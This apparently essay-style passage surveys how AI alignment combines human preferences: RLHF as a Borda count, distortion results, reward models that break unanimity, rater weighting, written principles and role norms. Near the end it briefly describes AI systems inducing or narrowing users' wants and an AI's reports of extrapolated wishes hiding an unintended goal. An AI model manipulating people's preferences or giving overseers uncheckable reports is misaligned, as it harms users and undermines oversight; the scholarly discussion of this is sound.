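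| | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest score. The scores imply that 63% of raters would pick B over A, but only 45% do. No three scores could match all the percentages, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

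Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the scores always rank answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, as a Borda count does. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with such a rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

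Training the language model then exaggerates the differences. In the simplest case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × score), where k is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the model originally gave each answer a third of the time, after training it would give B 55% of the time with k = 1 and 93% with k = 5. Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse.

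B may still be the best answer. A Borda count tends to favour answers that few people object to. Critics think this makes the results bland, but many people would want a chatbot to be careful about a local dispute. B is also better on average if the 45% mind A much more than the 55% like it.

The result also depends on details that have little to do with what people want, which is more worrying. If developers reduce the raters' choices to a majority verdict on each pair before fitting the scores, as many do, A comes first because a majority prefers it to both B and C. A also comes first if C makes up less than a tenth of the answers that raters compare. And if the chatbot produces nine versions of A that raters like equally, with one version each of B and C, all nine score higher than B. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to near-duplicates, but someone still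 has to decide when two answers are nearly the same.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time, instead of scoring each answer. In this case, it would always give A. In the example where Ann, Ben and Carl divide £100 and their majority preferences go in a circle, it would pick each proposal a third of the time. So the resident may get a recommendation or a list of arguments, depending on which method the developers used.

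### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether these methods at least serve users well on average. They measure this by a method's distortion, which is the largest possible value of

best achievable average utility ÷ average utility that the method achieves.

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could have been twice as well off on average. The method has to work without access to anyone's utility, which in the paper's model runs from 0 to 1 for each person and answer.

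If raters never made mistakes, their choices would show only which answer they preferred. The Borda count's distortion would then be unlimited. But real raters are inconsistent, and this turns out to help. Gölz and colleagues assume that someone whose utilities for two answers differ by d picks her preferred answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 5, someone with a difference of 0.1 picks the answer she prefers 62% of the time, and someone with a difference of 0.9 does so 99% of the time.

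Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B by 0.1 and 40% prefer B to A by 0.9. Without mistakes, A would win with 60% of the choices. With mistakes, B's share is

(0.6 × 38%) + (0.4 × 99%) ≈ 62%.

B is also better on average, so the raters' hesitation has revealed how strongly they feel.

How often raters pick an answer is a weaker signal of very strong preferences, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. Suppose that 90% of raters value A at 0.05 and B at 0, while 10% value B at 1 and A at 0. The first group picks A 56% of the time, so A wins with 51% of all choices. But choosing A gives users an average utility of 0.045, less than half the 0.1 they would get from B.

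Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Nash learning achieves the exact limit, which is about 2.53 at β = 5. RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the original language model has a distortion of at least about β when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves that the Borda count's distortion is never much more than β, however many options there are. This improved on an earlier upper bound that grew with the square of β.

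Gölz and colleagues found that the penalty can make the distortion of RLHF much worse. The distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit for some ways of choosing which answers to compare. The same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model.

In 2026, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the language model gives before RLHF. The paper studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. Without a mismatch, its distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. With a mismatch, the distortion is typically roughly proportional to β times the logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's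 frequency in the two sets. If that ratio is 20, the logarithm is about 3. In a summary for non-specialists, the paper concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

That is encouraging for developers who can ask raters about the language model's own recent answers. But it compares RLHF with what raters' choices can reveal rather than with an ideal system. With a distortion of 5, a chatbot could still give users only a fifth of the average utility they could have had, although typical cases should be much better than this worst case.

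The results also depend on what causes the mistakes. The formula overestimates how much Ann cares if she reads carefully and always picks the answer she slightly prefers, and underestimates how much Ben cares if he is tired and clicks almost at random. Using the same β for both assumes that people who choose equally consistently have equally strong preferences. Using Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in happiness as a common unit requires a similar assumption.

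In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) avoid this assumption. They assume instead that people report their rankings without error and that utility depends on a limited number of features of each answer. The distortion of the best rule that uses lotteries then grows with the square root of the number of features rather than with the number of possible answers, which matters because a chatbot can answer a question in countless ways.

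Asking each rater for more information would also help. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or two equally large groups may have strong opposing preferences. One comparison from each person can't distinguish these cases. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024), comparisons of two answers are not enough to identify different types of user, but rankings of three or more are. Halpern and colleagues say that the time someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

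### When every rater agrees and the score does not

A reward model may not respect unanimity, even though a Borda count always does. The model can't store a separate score for every possible answer. It calculates scores from an answer's features, so changing the score of one answer changes others as well. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model of this kind can give a higher score to an answer that every rater thinks is worse.

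*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen even with a single rater. Suppose she cares ten times as much about accuracy as about detail.

| | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the rater (detail + 10 × accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected answer | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Plain answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model has one weight for detail and another for accuracy, and their combined size is limited. Two of the three comparisons involve the long answer, which differs from the others mostly in detail. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on detail, and the corrected answer scores lower than the plain one. The small correction has too little effect on the overall fit to change this. With several raters, the model doesn't need an explicit limit, because large weights fit the raters'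 disagreements poorly.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more complicated reward model, whether its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Changing the data works better. If the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly, and the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount, a simple weighted score respects unanimity under suitable assumptions. But the score can still contradict the majority's ranking, even when that ranking has no cycles.

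These proofs show only that the failure is possible. They rely on answers placed very close together, and large groups of raters are seldom unanimous. The problem may matter more when developers replace raters with a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, and a few principles will often favor the same answer. A chatbot could then learn to prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

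In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) go further and look for changes to the language model that benefit every user. This requirement limits the changes training can make. In the flight-path question, everyone would welcome a chatbot that gave B instead of C, but switching between A and B in either direction would make somebody worse off.

### Who the raters are and how much each one counts

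When developers fit a reward model, they usually add up one term for each comparison. A rater who compares 1,000 pairs therefore has ten times the weight of one who compares 100. This is a strange way to weight people, since it reflects how much work they did rather than what they need or how strongly they feel.

Raters are also an unusual group, often contractors, students or workers in the technology industry. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a system trained on ratings from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than society's preferences.

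Finding a more representative group would not remove the disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written survey responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others to hear unpopular views. People openly disagreed about safety restrictions and about how human a chatbot should seem. The respondents all spoke English and did paid online work, so the full range of opinion is presumably wider.

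According to *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), the designer of any AI system that combines people's values has to decide whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Baum argues that the designer can't leave these decisions to society's combined values, because the decisions determine what those values are.

A designer could at least make explicit how much weight each person's preferences get. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's utility separately and add the utilities using chosen weights. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to support using a weighted sum, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Their method also lets the designer limit how much any person or group may lose.

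Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B, and that 55 people get one more unit of utility from A than from B, while 45 get one more from B. If the chatbot always gives A instead of tossing a coin, each person in the first group gains half a unit on average and each person in the second loses half a unit, so total utility rises by 5 units. If nobody may lose more than 0.2 units relative to the coin toss, the chatbot can give A at most 70% of the time, and total utility rises by 2 units. This limit reduces the total gain by 3 units, and the designer has to judge whether protecting the minority justifies that.

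### What people would pay for a perfect assistant

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also uses willingness to pay to decide which everyday tasks matter most in a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. In *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant that could give advice and carry out online tasks. Respondents stated the most they would have paid during 2025 for its help with each of up to 30 activities.

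The researchers kept only the 1,826 of 3,837 survey respondents who passed all five checks of attention and understanding. For each activity, they lowered the highest 5% of answers to the level just below them and averaged all the answers. They then aimed to collect tasks in proportion to these averages. The activities that qualified for at least one task were worth about $1.7 trillion a year to Americans. Household activities and services accounted for $505 billion of this (29%), and government services and civic obligations for $46 billion (about 3%).

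Yang and colleagues considered weighting activities by the time people spend on them, but rejected this for good reasons. People spend little time on their taxes relative to how much the result matters, and they spend many hours sleeping, which no assistant can do for them. Willingness to pay was only moderately related to household spending, wages and people's feelings during an activity.

They matched the sample to the country's income distribution but describe no distributional weights, so the benchmark has the same bias as an unweighted cost-benefit analysis. Suppose someone on $60,000 a year would pay $600 for help with investments, and someone on $15,000 would pay $100 for help with claiming benefits. At an elasticity of 1.3, a dollar matters about six times as much to the poorer person, so the two kinds of help do about the same amount of good. But the benchmark would contain six times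 as many tasks about investments as about benefits.

A company that sells AI assistants has good reason to measure what customers would pay, but willingness-to-pay figures are less suitable for deciding which uses of AI would help people most. Yang and colleagues call willingness to pay only a proxy for the assistant's value, and note that it depends on how well people can imagine such an assistant.

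### Written principles and extrapolated wishes

Developers can also correct preferences instead of reweighting them. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles. This works partly by excluding some preferences. If a resident wants help writing insults about people in the poorer district, some raters might enjoy the result and score it highly. A principle against cruelty keeps their enjoyment from affecting the comparison, just as an analyst might remove spite from a household's willingness to pay.

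Besides excluding some preferences, principles also replace people's judgments on matters where nobody's preference is malicious, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a dispute about a flight path. Principles can also conflict. If one favours direct answers and another favours neutrality, the developer needs a rule for combining them, and so still has to solve an aggregation problem, this time for principles instead of people's preferences.

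Who writes the list of principles also matters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that the principles drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on the work of AI laboratories, and that the only more participatory version they found consulted only Americans. Halpern and colleagues regard a constitution as a product of preference aggregation. That seems right if the public helps to write it, but if a company writes it alone, the public's preferences may hardly enter, and the company has to defend the principles on other grounds.

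Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is closer to idealisation. As Baum describes it, an AI system would observe people's values and work out what they would value if they were as intelligent as the system. This goes much further than telling Ron which medicine works. A person as intelligent as a very advanced AI system might be so different from her present self that it would be unclear why anyone should have to follow her wishes. People's extrapolated wishes might also still conflict.

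There is also a new difficulty, because people may have no way to check an AI system's report of what they would want if they were vastly more intelligent. An error in the system's reasoning, or a goal its developers never intended, could look just like a surprising truth about what people really want. By contrast, when an analyst removes the £300 that a household would pay because of a false belief about hearing, the household can look at the evidence and see why.

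Modest idealisation is much easier to defend. A rater who shares Ron's false belief would choose the answer that recommends medicine B. Developers are less likely to reward a confident mistake if they first give her reliable medical information, or ask a doctor to compare the answers instead. Chatbots still invent facts despite many requests for truthfulness, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suspect shows that current methods miss what people actually want.

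### Norms for each role

Some philosophers and computer scientists think AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject fitting one powerful system to the preferences of all humanity. They propose that people agree on norms for each kind of system based on its purpose. They also object that developers confuse a rater's judgment about a particular norm with her overall preference. Someone might enjoy a rude answer more than a polite one but still think a chatbot shouldn't give it.

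This approach is appealing in the flight path case because raters who disagree about which answer is best in general might agree about what an assistant in a particular role should do. An assistant that works for the airport authority should probably set out both sides, while one that helps residents campaign could argue for moving the aircraft. Similarly, a tax assistant should fill in a return correctly, even if most raters think the tax is too high.

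Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences adequately represent what people value. A choice between two answers doesn't show the rater's reasons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that it can't show whether the rater is expressing a personal taste or a view about the public good. Similarly, when a tenant asked for an extra £60 on grounds of justice, the amount alone didn't show that reason.

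Later work suggests that norms still require some aggregation. In Hollender and Kraiczy's work, principles act as the voters, and a reward model can still override them when they all agree. People who agree that a chatbot should be truthful may disagree about what truthfulness requires. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead keep individual preferences but add limits on harm, which could protect people much as an agreed norm would.

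Roles still seem useful because they reduce the disagreement. They help least with a general-purpose chatbot, which might act as a tutor, a doctor's assistant and a campaigner within a few hours. Someone would have to decide which role applied, and a user could claim whichever role allowed what she wanted.

### Systems that change what people want

A flight path may change people's preferences, as when a household gets used to noise. A chatbot can influence people's preferences more directly, by giving them information, recommending things and persuading them, while also learning from what they say they want. This makes their preferences weaker evidence of what is good for them.

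Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system may become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Suppose someone would pay $100 a year for an assistant to manage her money. After three years she has forgotten how to do it herself and would pay $400, though the assistant's help may be no better than before. Some or all of the extra $300 may reflect her dependence on the assistant, but a survey of willingness to pay would record the full $300 as an increase in value.

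The same could happen with ratings. If a chatbot always gives B, some people who used to prefer A may come to think that a good answer never takes sides. The next group of raters would then score B even higher. Their scores would be good evidence that people like what they are getting, but much weaker evidence that B was the better answer in the first place.

Harsanyi's test of what people would prefer if they were well informed is less helpful here, because the system may also control what information they get. Baum lists several other ways to bias a combined judgment, such as changing who counts as a member of society or asking loaded questions. He notes that an AI system that follows society's current values may create an incentive to change them.

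Changing what people want can be good. Teachers do it, and a chatbot that explained how noise affects sleep might give the poorer households good reason to ask for more than £200. Baum accepts that some ways of shaping people's values are good, but argues that we need a separate ethical standard to identify them. Asking people afterwards whether they approve would be unreliable, because people who had been successfully manipulated would tend to approve.

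Developers could partly protect evidence of what people want from the system's influence by asking them before they use it, or by comparing users with similar people who never use it. They could also look at outcomes such as sleep, debt or friendships, as an analyst might check a household's willingness to accept against its sleep records. Ruan would go further and judge AI by whether it gives people lasting abilities to live well. This avoids treating every new want as a benefit, but it requires deciding which abilities matter, and people disagree about that too.

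### Is pooling preferences good enough?

The usual methods of combining preferences probably work well enough for many questions. Most people want a chatbot to add up a bill correctly, for example, and Halpern and colleagues accept that these methods have worked well where raters largely agree. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly finds that RLHF can work well when the goal is clear. Where raters disagree, the losses may be moderate. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) tested reward learning on simulated users modelled on real ones. The standard method disagreed with the population's preferences 12% of the time, and a different way of fitting the scores reduced this to 8%.

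However, average utility can be high even when the same people keep losing out. If the 45% who prefer B to A also disagree with the majority about religion, humour and politics, a chatbot that follows the majority will serve them badly on all of these. Average utility is also not always the right target. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could reject a chatbot with the highest possible average utility.

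A chatbot can give A to one user and B to another, whereas governments usually must choose one outcome for everyone, such as an airport's flight path. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that a single system does best by following the average across types of user, but developers need to know something about the raters to do this. With several systems, or one that adapts to each user, developers need not settle for the average. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* similarly argues for keeping a range of answers available and choosing between them once the user's goal is known.

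Personalised answers fit the case for consumer sovereignty, since a user who wants brief replies imposes nothing on anyone who likes long ones. But Halpern and colleagues mention that personalisation may narrow what people learn and reinforce what they already believe. Some answers also affect other people. If Ben asks for help in frightening Ann out of her home, giving him the answer he prefers doesn't respect her sovereignty.

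The disagreement is hardest to avoid when an AI system helps make a public decision. Suppose the airport authority asks an AI system to recommend a flight path. The system may have been trained on the combined judgments of contractors who live nowhere near the airport, with the most weight given to those who compared the most answers. A British analyst who applied distributional weights would also have to show the minister the unweighted sum. The system's recommendation might depend just as much on weights, but the authority would have no unweighted result to show how much difference they made.
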